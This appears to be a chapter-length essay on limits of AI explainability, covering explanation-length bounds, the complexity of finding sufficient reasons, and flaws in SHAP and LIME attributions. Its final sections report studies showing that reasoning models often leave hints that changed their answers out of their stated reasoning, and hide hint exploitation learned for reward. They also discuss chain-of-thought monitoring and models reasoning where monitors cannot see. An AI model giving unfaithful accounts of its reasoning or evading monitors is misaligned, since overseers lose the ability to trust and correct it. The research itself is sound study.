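If a simple model did the job equally well, a lender could avoid the complexity gap by using that one. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, therefore relate the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. Their result covers models with random outputs, including language models, and uses three quantities:

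- *Log perplexity* measures performance. If the model gives the correct output *y* for input *x* a probability of *Q*(*y*|*x*), its log perplexity is −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*). A probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits and certainty gives zero, so lower is better.
- A *completely faithful explanation* is a text from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every output to any precision. Its length in bits is ℓ(*x*).
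- The *complexity of the environment*, *C*(*y*|*x*), is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input.

Averaged over inputs, these satisfy

average of −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) + average of ℓ(*x*) + small terms ≥ average of *C*(*y*|*x*)

where the small terms are a fixed constant and twice the logarithm of the explanation's length.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a program. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use them to design a code with short codewords for likely outputs. The codeword for the correct output is then about as long as the log perplexity. The explanation and the codeword can produce the correct output from the input, so together they cannot be shorter than the shortest program that does so.

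Suppose correct outputs have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's log perplexity averages 2,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation then needs at least about 8,000 bits. So four conditions cannot all hold: a complex environment, a model that performs well, an explanation that is completely faithful, and an explanation short enough for people to understand. Giving up one of them removes the conflict. For example, a model that gives every possible output the same probability is useless, but that description of it is short and completely faithful.

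Suzuki and Wang point out that a language model's parameter file counts as a completely faithful explanation of the model. The file for a small model, with 7 billion parameters compressed to four bits each, has 28 billion bits. Someone reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so they would need about seven years to finish it.

The inequality does not show that every faithful explanation must be nearly that long. The 8,000 bits in the example are only about 200 words. A program can always print the correct output, so *C*(*y*|*x*) is never much greater than the length of the output. For a chatbot's reply, the inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the reply. For a single decision to approve or reject, it requires no minimum length, because the fixed constant is larger than one bit. It becomes more informative if many decisions are treated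 as one long output, because a single global explanation then has to cover them all.

Luck also has to be subtracted, because only patterns that the model has learned make a faithful explanation longer. A thousand coin tosses take about 1,000 bits to write down, but even the best possible predictor has a log perplexity of 1,000 bits, so there is nothing left to explain. This fits the results on consumer credit, where repayment depends heavily on luck and the EBM, which is its own exact explanation, loses almost no accuracy. Suzuki and Wang's advice that AI governance should always assume that explanations are not completely faithful is too broad for such models.

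Probably no short program can produce good text. Suzuki and Wang offer this as a hypothesis and point out that generated text was poor until large models arrived. Nobody can confirm it by calculation, because the complexity in question, the length of the shortest such program, is not computable.

### Finding a reason can take too long

Even when a short and exact explanation exists, a computer may be unable to find it in a reasonable time. Computer scientists have studied this problem mostly for *sufficient reasons*, which are sets of features whose values guarantee the output regardless of the values of the other features. Feature attributions do not provide this guarantee, and separate impossibility results apply to them.

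A bank might reject anyone with a past bankruptcy, and also anyone with both a low income and high debts. An applicant with all three problems then has two sufficient reasons for rejection, which share no features. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a single decision by a tree can have exponentially many smallest sufficient reasons, so an applicant who sees one of them may be unaware of many others.

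*Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) reports that computers can find one sufficient reason quickly for decision trees and linear models. For a tree, the computer can start with all the features and go through them one at a time, dropping each one if the rest still guarantee the output. The result has no unnecessary features, but it may not be the shortest reason. If the computer drops the bankruptcy first, it ends up with low income and high debts, although the bankruptcy alone would have been enough.

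Finding the smallest reason is much harder. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that the problem is NP-complete for decision trees. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A method that always found the smallest reason in polynomial time could be adapted to solve every problem in the huge class called NP in polynomial time too. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists. The problem is easy for linear models, because one can rank the features by how strongly they support the outcome and keep just enough of the top ones. Multilayer neural networks are harder than trees, because even checking whether a given set of features guarantees the output is intractable.

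The hardness result for decision trees, a standard example of an interpretable model, describes how the worst case grows as trees get larger. A computer can easily handle a tree small enough to read. Short reasons are also easy to search for. With thirty features, there are only 4,525 ways to choose one, two or three of them, and a computer can test them all on a tree. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) uses this kind of exhaustive search to show that hard explanation problems can become tractable when the explanations are small. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), finding a reason with no unnecessary features is hard in theory for random forests, but existing methods do it efficiently in practice. For a few other families of models, the methods fail at large scale.

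Counterfactuals are easier to find for trees. The computer goes through every branch that ends in the opposite decision and counts how many of the applicant's features would have to change to reach it. For neural networks, finding the smallest such change is again NP-hard, as *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) recounts.

A reason that guarantees the model's output for every possible combination of the other features can be very long, so some researchers accept one that fixes the output with, say, 95% probability. This makes the search harder, because adding a true fact about an applicant can now lower the probability. For example, when someone gets a loan despite a low income, approval is less likely once the low income is included in the reason. A search that drops features one at a time may therefore stop too early. Even for decision trees, finding such a reason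 for a single decision, with no unnecessary features, is NP-hard.

Bassan and colleagues prove that the global version is easier to compute. It measures the chance that two randomly chosen people who match on the selected features get the same decision. In the toy loan example, that chance is 58% with no features selected, 76% with income, and 100% with income and residence. Adding a feature never lowers the chance, so an auditor can find an explanation by dropping features one at a time. On a fixed dataset, this procedure is fast for any model that is quick to run, including neural networks. The explanation shows the auditor which features matter overall, but a rejected applicant wants a reason for one decision, which is harder to compute.

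These hardness results depend only on P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved assumption that no polynomial-time method solves every problem in NP. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* (2022) relied on a stronger assumption, the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, to show that building a small surrogate decision tree to approximate a given function takes more than polynomial time. Under that hypothesis, solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, even for algorithms that make random choices. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the ordinary version, as Lance Fortnow described that month in "The Exponential Time Refutation", so the randomised version is false too. The 2022 paper therefore no longer supports that lower bound, although the refutation does not provide a fast way to build surrogate trees. NP-hardness still rules out polynomial-time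 methods unless P = NP, but it does not by itself imply exponential running times.

### Learned models are not random rules

Anyone who has the training code, the training records and a note of any random choices can rerun the training and get the same model. A model's Kolmogorov complexity therefore cannot be much greater than their combined length. A thousand records with twenty yes-or-no features and one outcome each take up 21,000 bits, and a basic training algorithm adds a few pages of code. A typical random rule on the same features takes more than a million bits to describe. This limit is much less informative for language models, because their training data are enormous.

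The same example shows that an explanation can be short and still useless. "Run this algorithm on these records", with the code and records attached, is completely faithful to the loan model but gives a rejected applicant no useful information. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness only as a necessary condition for understanding, which is enough for an impossibility proof. Rao goes too far by equating a function's complexity with the "minimal cognitive resources needed to understand" it.

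How much a short explanation conveys also depends on what the reader already knows. "It translates French into English" tells a lot to someone who speaks both languages. In Suzuki and Wang's inequality, such knowledge would belong to the program that interprets the explanation, and the fixed constant grows with the length of that program. So the more the reader knows, the less the inequality requires the text to contain.

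Many tasks do not need a complete match. LIME exposed the fault in the newsgroup classifier by highlighting a few irrelevant words, and a borrower may need only one true reason for a rejection. But readers cannot tell from an incomplete explanation where it fails. To find where a surrogate fails, an auditor would have to compare its outputs with those of the lender's model for each group of applicants.

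### Does regulation demand the impossible?

Rao argues that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations all at once. The argument depends on measuring error by the worst case. For a decision to approve or reject, an explanation that disagrees with the model in one of 1,048,576 cases then has the same error as one that disagrees in every case. Its average error is about 0.0001%, which most regulators would surely call negligible. The argument is even weaker for numerical scores, because it only shows that the error is at least the smallest possible difference between two scores, which can be almost zero.

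Rao suggests that several existing rules, including the EU's AI Act and the US Federal Reserve's guidance on models in banking, may contain contradictory demands. But in the passages Rao quotes, the AI Act requires "sufficient transparency" and that users be able to "interpret the system's output". A company could meet both requirements without a short program that reproduces every output of its model. US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, but they do not need such a program either, because each explanation covers a single decision. Rao's objection does apply to a rule that demands "full explainability" of any model, however complex, and allows no error.

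Rao's practical advice is better than the impossibility claim. Regulators should specify how much error they will accept, for what purpose and over which inputs. A surrogate could meet a standard of 99% agreement across all applicants and still be wrong about everyone in a group that makes up 1% of them. Requiring 99% agreement within each group would prevent this. Regulators could also restrict firms to models simple enough to explain in full. That would reduce accuracy only slightly in consumer credit, but it would rule out every capable language model.

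## Why feature attributions disagree and mislead

Feature attributions are meant to show how much each feature contributed to one output, not to reproduce the whole model. But the size of a contribution is undefined until someone chooses what to compare the output with, and different choices give different numbers for the same model and person.

### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP uses a calculation from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to split a team's winnings among players who may achieve more together than apart. The players join one at a time, and each receives the resulting change in winnings. That change depends on who has already joined, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order.

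In SHAP the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. A feature that has not yet joined still needs some value, because the model cannot run on a half-empty form. SHAP borrows the missing values from a comparison group called the background data. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the features in the set *S* have the applicant's own values and the rest come from the background. With *d* features in total, the attribution for feature *i* is

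φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The difference on the right is the change when *i* joins the features in *S*. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only this division has all three of the following desirable properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the background average. A missing feature gets zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution does not fall. This is an advantage over cruder ways of splitting the credit, but the proof takes *v* as given. The analyst still has to choose the background, which no theorem determines.

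### One rejection, several attributions

The toy loan model approves only applicants with both a high income and a long residence, so it rejects a high earner with a short residence. An approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. Across both groups, half the applicants have a high income and 60% have a long residence, and the two features are independent. The model approves 30% of applicants, so its output of 0 for this high earner is 0.30 below the average.

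Suppose income joins first. Setting income to "high" and drawing residence from the population raises the average output from 0.30 to 0.60, so income gets +0.30. Setting residence to "short" then lowers it to 0, so residence gets −0.60. If residence joins first, it lowers the output from 0.30 to 0 and gets −0.30. Income then changes nothing and gets 0. Averaging the two orders gives +0.15 for income and −0.45 for residence, which add up to −0.30, the total change in output.

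We now compare the same applicant with one approved person, who has a high income and a long residence. Both people have a high income, so income gets 0 in either order. Changing the residence from long to short lowers the output from 1 to 0, so residence gets −1.

The next comparison is with someone who has a low income and a short residence. The output starts at 0, and raising the income leaves it at 0 because the residence is still too short, so income gets 0. Residence also gets 0, because it is the same for both people.

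If the comparison is instead with someone who has a low income and a long residence, income gets +1 and residence gets −1 when income joins first, and both get 0 when residence joins first. The averages are +0.5 for income and −0.5 for residence, even though the model rejects both people.

| Comparison | Income | Residence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | +0.15 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| High income, long residence (approved) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
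| Low income, long residence (rejected) | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Low income, short residence (rejected) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for the whole population average the comparisons with individuals, weighted by each type's share of applicants. The approved type makes up 30% of applicants, and the type with a low income and a long residence makes up another 30%. Everyone else contributes zero, so the figure for residence is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.45.

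Every row is correct, and the model is the same throughout. The zeros in the last row appear because there is no difference in output to divide up. A reader who concluded from them that residence did not matter would be badly wrong, because a longer residence would have reversed the decision.

A lender that wanted to hide its residence rule could therefore fill the background data with people who had also moved recently, which would make both attributions zero for this applicant. *RelShap* (2026), which proposes a variant of SHAP, cites earlier work showing that manipulated or heavily skewed background data can substantially distort SHAP explanations. It also argues that choosing between the training data and the full dataset makes little difference when the two have similar distributions. That argument does not cover a company that chooses background data to hide a rule.

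A GAM without pairwise terms removes part of the ambiguity, because the order in which features are added doesn't change their attributions. Each feature's attribution is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height over the background data. The attribution still depends on the choice of background data, but anyone can look at the curve directly.

### How LIME fits its surrogate

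LIME's attributions are the weights of its local surrogate, the linear formula *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × [ *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*) ]² + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the model, *z* runs over the altered copies of the applicant, π(*z*) is the weight of each copy, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty that keeps the formula simple.

For the rejected high earner there are only four possible copies, counting the original. Suppose LIME makes each equally often, applies no penalty, and divides a copy's weight by four for every feature that differs. The best-fitting formula then gives +0.2 to the high income and −0.8 to the short residence. If all four copies count equally, the figures become +0.5 and −0.5. As the weight concentrates on the closest copies, the figures approach 0 and −1. LIME thus has its own version of SHAP's problem, because somebody has to decide how much less to count copies that differ more from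 the original.

The formula can also be inaccurate for people who differ from the applicant. With the weights of +0.2 and −0.8, it gives a score of 0.64 to someone with a low income and a long residence, whom the model rejects outright. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that even an absurd LIME result, such as a larger loan request improving the chance of approval, reveals only an error somewhere near the applicant. The decision about that applicant may still be right.

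Lundberg and Lee regard LIME's weights as rules of thumb. They found a weighting that makes the same kind of linear fit return exact Shapley values, and used it to build Kernel SHAP, which works with any model. Calculating the values exactly requires the model's output for every set of features. Twenty features have more than a million sets, so Kernel SHAP usually uses a sample of them.

### Applicants who do not exist

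To calculate an attribution, SHAP might combine an applicant's age of 22 with thirty years of employment taken from someone in the background dataset. It includes the model's output for this combination in its average, even though no such person appears in the training data and training therefore did little to determine that output.

Suppose half of all applicants have a high income and own a home, and the other half have neither. Three models could then make identical decisions about every real applicant. For an approved applicant, SHAP with the whole population as background gives them different attributions:

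| The model approves if the applicant | Income | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|
| has a high income | +0.50 | 0 |
| owns a home | 0 | +0.50 |
| has a high income and owns a home | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The differences come entirely from imaginary high earners who rent and imaginary low earners who own. They reflect how each model works, but a learned model's output for imaginary people may be little more than an accident of training. A dishonest developer could also exploit the use of imaginary people by building a model that applies one rule to realistic applicants and a more presentable rule to imaginary ones.

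The alternative, called the conditional version, fills in missing values only from people who share the known ones. The table uses the marginal version. Under the conditional version, a high income in this example always comes with a home, and all three models get +0.25 for each feature. This removes the imaginary applicants, but it gives home ownership half the credit in a model that ignores it.

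*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a tension between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then suggested treating the features as independent to simplify the calculation, which produces the marginal version. The two versions agree when the features are independent, as income and residence are in the toy example, but in most real tables the features are dependent.

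Scoring every feature separately may be a mistake. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes crediting groups of features instead. An explanation of the home-ownership models could credit "high income and a home" as one item, though it would no longer show which of the two the model uses.

### Questions that attributions cannot settle

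*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that one cannot in general infer from a positive attribution that more of the feature would raise the score, or from a zero that the feature has no effect. People often make both inferences. Some medical researchers, for instance, took Shapley values near zero to identify eligibility criteria that had no effect on a cancer trial's survival result.

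Their theorem covers every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the background. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients, which is used mainly for neural networks, adds up the model's slope along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

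The problem arises even in a model with only one feature, income. If the model gives a score of 50 to someone earning £30,000, and the average score over the background is 40, completeness requires the attribution for income to be +10. But the score could be rising, falling or flat around £30,000, because the scores at distant incomes can still bring the average to 40. The attribution combines the model's behaviour near this person's income with its behaviour far from it, and a reader cannot separate the two.

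Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. Suppose an analyst wants to tell, from the attribution alone, whether a model responds in one way or another when a feature changes near a given person. The analyst's *sensitivity* is the probability of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and the *specificity* is the probability of correctly ruling it out when it is absent, both for the least favourable model. The theorem is that

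specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and tossing a coin already achieves equality. This applies to finding out whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the score, which matters for recourse. It also applies to finding out whether the model reacts to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the person's value, and the background must include values outside that neighbourhood. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with whatever distant behaviour is needed to produce the same attribution. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second condition, but linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere. The theorem also doesn't cover the toy loan model's yes-or-no features, although that model's row of zeros shows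 the same danger.

The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions might work better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved individual features by up to 10% of their range in either direction and recorded how the model responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Simpler local methods, including LIME and the plain gradient (the model's slope at the input), sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

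The experiments used small networks, so they do not show how SHAP performs on the boosted trees that many lenders use. They do suggest that the theorem matters beyond contrived models.

Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest testing the model's behaviour directly, without attributions, by changing the feature and running the model again. If each random change has at least a 10% chance of exposing an effect, 22 runs have a 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%, chance of finding it. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together, and one of their examples, which has ten features, takes roughly 20,000 runs.

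### The disagreement problem

Data scientists who compare methods run into these difficulties at work. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at US companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. They worried most when methods picked different top features, ranked features differently or gave the same feature opposite signs. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable anyway.

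Krishna and colleagues then measured the conflicts, using LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods. One test used a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk categories from seven features. For ten of the fifteen pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Seven features allow only 128 sets, and the researchers ran them all, so sampling error in SHAP did not cause the disagreement.

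The methods disagreed more on the German credit dataset, which has twenty features, and more still on a model that sorted news articles by topic. For the news model, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top eleven words. On photographs divided into meaningful regions, though, LIME and SHAP shared about 95% of their top regions. But when the features were single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was 0.001.

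To see how people choose between conflicting explanations, the researchers showed pairs of them to 25 participants from universities and industry. Participants chose SHAP in about two thirds of the conflicts in which it appeared. They often gave reasons unrelated to the case at hand, such as a method's theory or how recently its paper came out. About a third of the reasons were that one explanation matched intuition better. Relying on intuition is worrying because an explanation is most useful for finding faults when it is surprising. A developer who expected the newsgroup classifier to rely on religious vocabulary might have rejected LIME's correct result.

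The paper's most quoted finding is that 86% of respondents either used an arbitrary rule to resolve conflicts or did not know how to resolve them. That is 12 of only 14 people, all of whom had met the problem in their own work. The other two proposed measuring faithfulness, which is the sensible answer if they can find a measure that fits their purpose.

### Sanity checks for image explanations

Researchers had already found a more basic fault in explanations of image classifiers. These are usually saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after.

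The maps changed, as they should, for the plain gradient and for GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even though the network had lost everything it had learned. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a convincing explanation of the label "bird", whatever the network is doing.

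A second check used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. These networks had memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the object's shape, so Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could easily mistake them for legitimate maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these checks depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when tested on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. The original failures may therefore be partly due to images in which any sensible map would highlight the same object. Still, passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change when the model changes and be wrong both times.

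### Evaluations from 2026

Later work has found that SHAP's explanations can change from one run to the next. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran it repeatedly on the same trained model and the same person, drawing a new background sample of 100 people each time. In one case from the German credit data, two runs for an applicant the model confidently rejected shared none of their top three features. The top three were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, current account and credit history in the other.

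That case was extreme for German credit, where the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs or more. The rankings were much less stable on a larger dataset of 45,000 borrowers. For a neural network trained on that data, the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons between runs, and a better sampling method reduced this only to 32%.

The attributions themselves changed very little. Hwang and colleagues think several features are probably nearly tied, so a tiny change reorders them. This may not matter to a developer who sees the whole chart, but it matters to an applicant who receives only the top few reasons, because a near-tie can decide which reasons appear. Larger backgrounds should help, but computing time limits their size. Computing explanations once for 9,000 people, with a background of 100, took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics chip.

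One shortcut is to replace the background with a few typical profiles. This made the results much more consistent from run to run, but it changed what each borrower was compared with. For the 45,000 borrowers, the top three features then differed markedly from the full-background result in 78% to 90% of comparisons.

Changing the model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that made identical predictions on 24 datasets. In about 35% of pairs, the SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5, and these conflicts were concentrated between different types of model, such as trees and linear models. This disagreement doesn't necessarily mean SHAP is wrong, because two models can reach the same yes-or-no decisions by different calculations, as the three home-ownership models do, and faithful explanations of them should then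 differ. The result is better evidence that no single model's explanation should be treated as a fact about borrowers.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley values while keeping the method of calculation the same. None was best on every measure. One version came first in a test that restores features in order of importance and tracks how quickly the model's confidence recovers, but it was the least stable when the input changed slightly. A vendor could truthfully call it the best or the worst, depending on which test they reported.

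Results for language models are no more encouraging so far. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features that a separate network had extracted from inside a language model, then compared the attributions with the measured effects of intervening on the model. Most of the apparent agreement was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

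### What a stated comparison fixes

Defenders of attributions reply that much of this disagreement is only apparent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods rest on different assumptions about baselines and missing features. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), on neural networks that simulate physical systems, also recommends publishing the baseline with every attribution, because "different baselines answer different questions".

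The reply works well for the loan example. Attributions of 0 for income and −1 for residence are correct for explaining why the model rejected this applicant but approved another with the same income. For explaining how the applicant's features moved the output away from the population average, the correct values are +0.15 and −0.45. Neither explanation is misleading as long as the comparison appears next to the numbers.

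Even if the lender states the comparison, the top reasons can still change between runs, and the model's outputs for imaginary people are still not meaningful. Few rejected borrowers want to know how much each feature contributed to their distance from an average. A counterfactual explanation would be more useful to most of them, and the lender can find one by changing the residence to "long" and running the model once.

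Attributions are more useful to developers, who may have thousands of features and no idea which to test. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and an attribution can help find those parts. When LIME highlights a word like "Posting", the developer can delete it, rerun the classifier and see whether the prediction changes.

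## What a language model's stated reasoning and internal workings reveal

Unlike a credit score, a language model can write an explanation of its own output. If a loan officer asks a model why it recommended refusing an applicant, it will reply with a fluent reason, such as a gap in employment. It generates this reason the way it generates all its text, by choosing one likely word after another. People often cite employment gaps when they refuse loans, so the model is likely to give that reason whether or not the gap affected its recommendation.

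Most leading models now also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is more plausibly a cause of the answer, because the model uses its earlier words to generate later ones. In a long multiplication, the final digits may depend on intermediate results that the model has written down. On an easier question, the model may favour an answer before it writes any reasoning, and the reasoning may only lead up to that answer. Developers commonly train these models by rewarding correct answers, so a misleading account of how the model reached a correct answer earns the same reward as an accurate one.

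Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning affects its answer by changing that reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

### Planting a hint

Tampering with the reasoning cannot show whether it leaves something out. To test for omissions, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the cause, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Unlike in most tests of feature attributions, the researchers know at least one thing that a faithful explanation has to include.

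Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They biased the prompts, for example by giving worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern, or by attributing an answer to an authority. According to Young, these biases systematically shifted the models' answers but were never mentioned in the written reasoning.

Anthropic ran a larger test on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), using six kinds of hint. By Young's account, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using it in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily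 more complete.

Young repeated the test in 2026 on twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong answer. Five of the hints were in words, and in about a third of those runs the model switched to the wrong answer. Young measured acknowledgement of the hints in two ways. In the stricter method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The looser method accepted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and left unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

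| What the hint claimed | Switched answers | Acknowledged, strict judge | Acknowledged, looser method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
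| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest in the professor row. By the looser method, almost all of the reasoning mentioned the professor, but the strict judge found that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. In the remaining cases, a reader would see the hint but could still think the model had reached the answer on its merits.

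Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. Young's sixth hint only reordered the answers to put the wrong one first, and models switched to it in 186 runs, or about 3%. If roughly that many of the 650 switches in the first row would have happened without a hint, they account for more than a quarter of the total. In those cases, reasoning that left out the hint would have been faithful.

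Overall, the strict judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size predicted it poorly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's test. Young's suggested explanations are that the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition, and the model may have changed between the tests. Neither figure is a general rate of honesty for DeepSeek-R1, because the results depend heavily on the wording of the hint and the choice of judge.

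### Reasoning, replies and dogs

Users may see only the final reply, which reveals much less than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the reply did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. In Young's test, the replies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, never mentioned the hint, although its reasoning did in 93% of cases. Young interprets such gaps as systematic suppression. However, the prompts asked the models to select one answer, so the replies may have omitted the hint because they were brief and gave no reasons at all.

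Counting switched answers also misses smaller effects. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measured how hints changed the probability of each answer in three families of open models. A hint added a roughly constant amount to the hinted answer's log-odds, the scale on which a GAM adds up its curves. If that amount were 2, a hint would raise an answer's probability from 50% to 88%, or from 5% to 28%. In the second case the model would probably still give a different answer, so the standard experiment would record no influence.

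Guo and colleagues attributed the hint to a professor, a friend or a dog. The shift persisted even when they described the source as inaccurate or warned the model not to trust it. One small model's reasoning included the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition." That reasoning may well be faithful, and it is useful because it exposes a bad reason for the answer.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, report that models sometimes answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", giving a plausible argument each time. The likely cause is a bias towards yes or no that neither argument mentions. The rates reached 13% for some production models but were 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. These rates are far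 lower than the omission rates for hints partly because they count contradictions, and a model can leave out a cause without contradicting itself.

### Reading the reasoning for warning signs

Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can help people catch dangerous behaviour without exactly matching the model's computation. If an agent's reasoning contains a plan to cheat on a test, an overseer can act on it, whatever else the reasoning omits. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) reports that models are poor at controlling what their reasoning contains, which should make it harder for them to hide such a plan. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.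 Reasoning like this could help an overseer look for problems, but it would not show everything that affected a decision.

This advantage may be shrinking. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As a network does more of its work without writing it down, an overseer can learn less from the text, even if the text is accurate. Lindsey gives this as a reason to inspect the network directly.

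### Several concepts in one neuron

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by studying its internal parts. Neurons are the obvious place to start. A neuron in a language model combines its inputs into a single number, its activation. It multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to a running total, which later layers use. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a summary of Anthropic's research from 2023, explains that researchers know this arithmetic exactly but do not know why it leads to the behaviour they see. They can record every neuron, and silence or stimulate any of them to see how the output changes.

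The difficulty was that many neurons seemed to have several unrelated jobs. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which several concepts share a neuron because the network has more concepts to represent than neurons. Two neurons, for instance, can represent three concepts:

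| Concept in the text | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1 | 0 |
| Cats | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cars | −0.5 | −0.87 |

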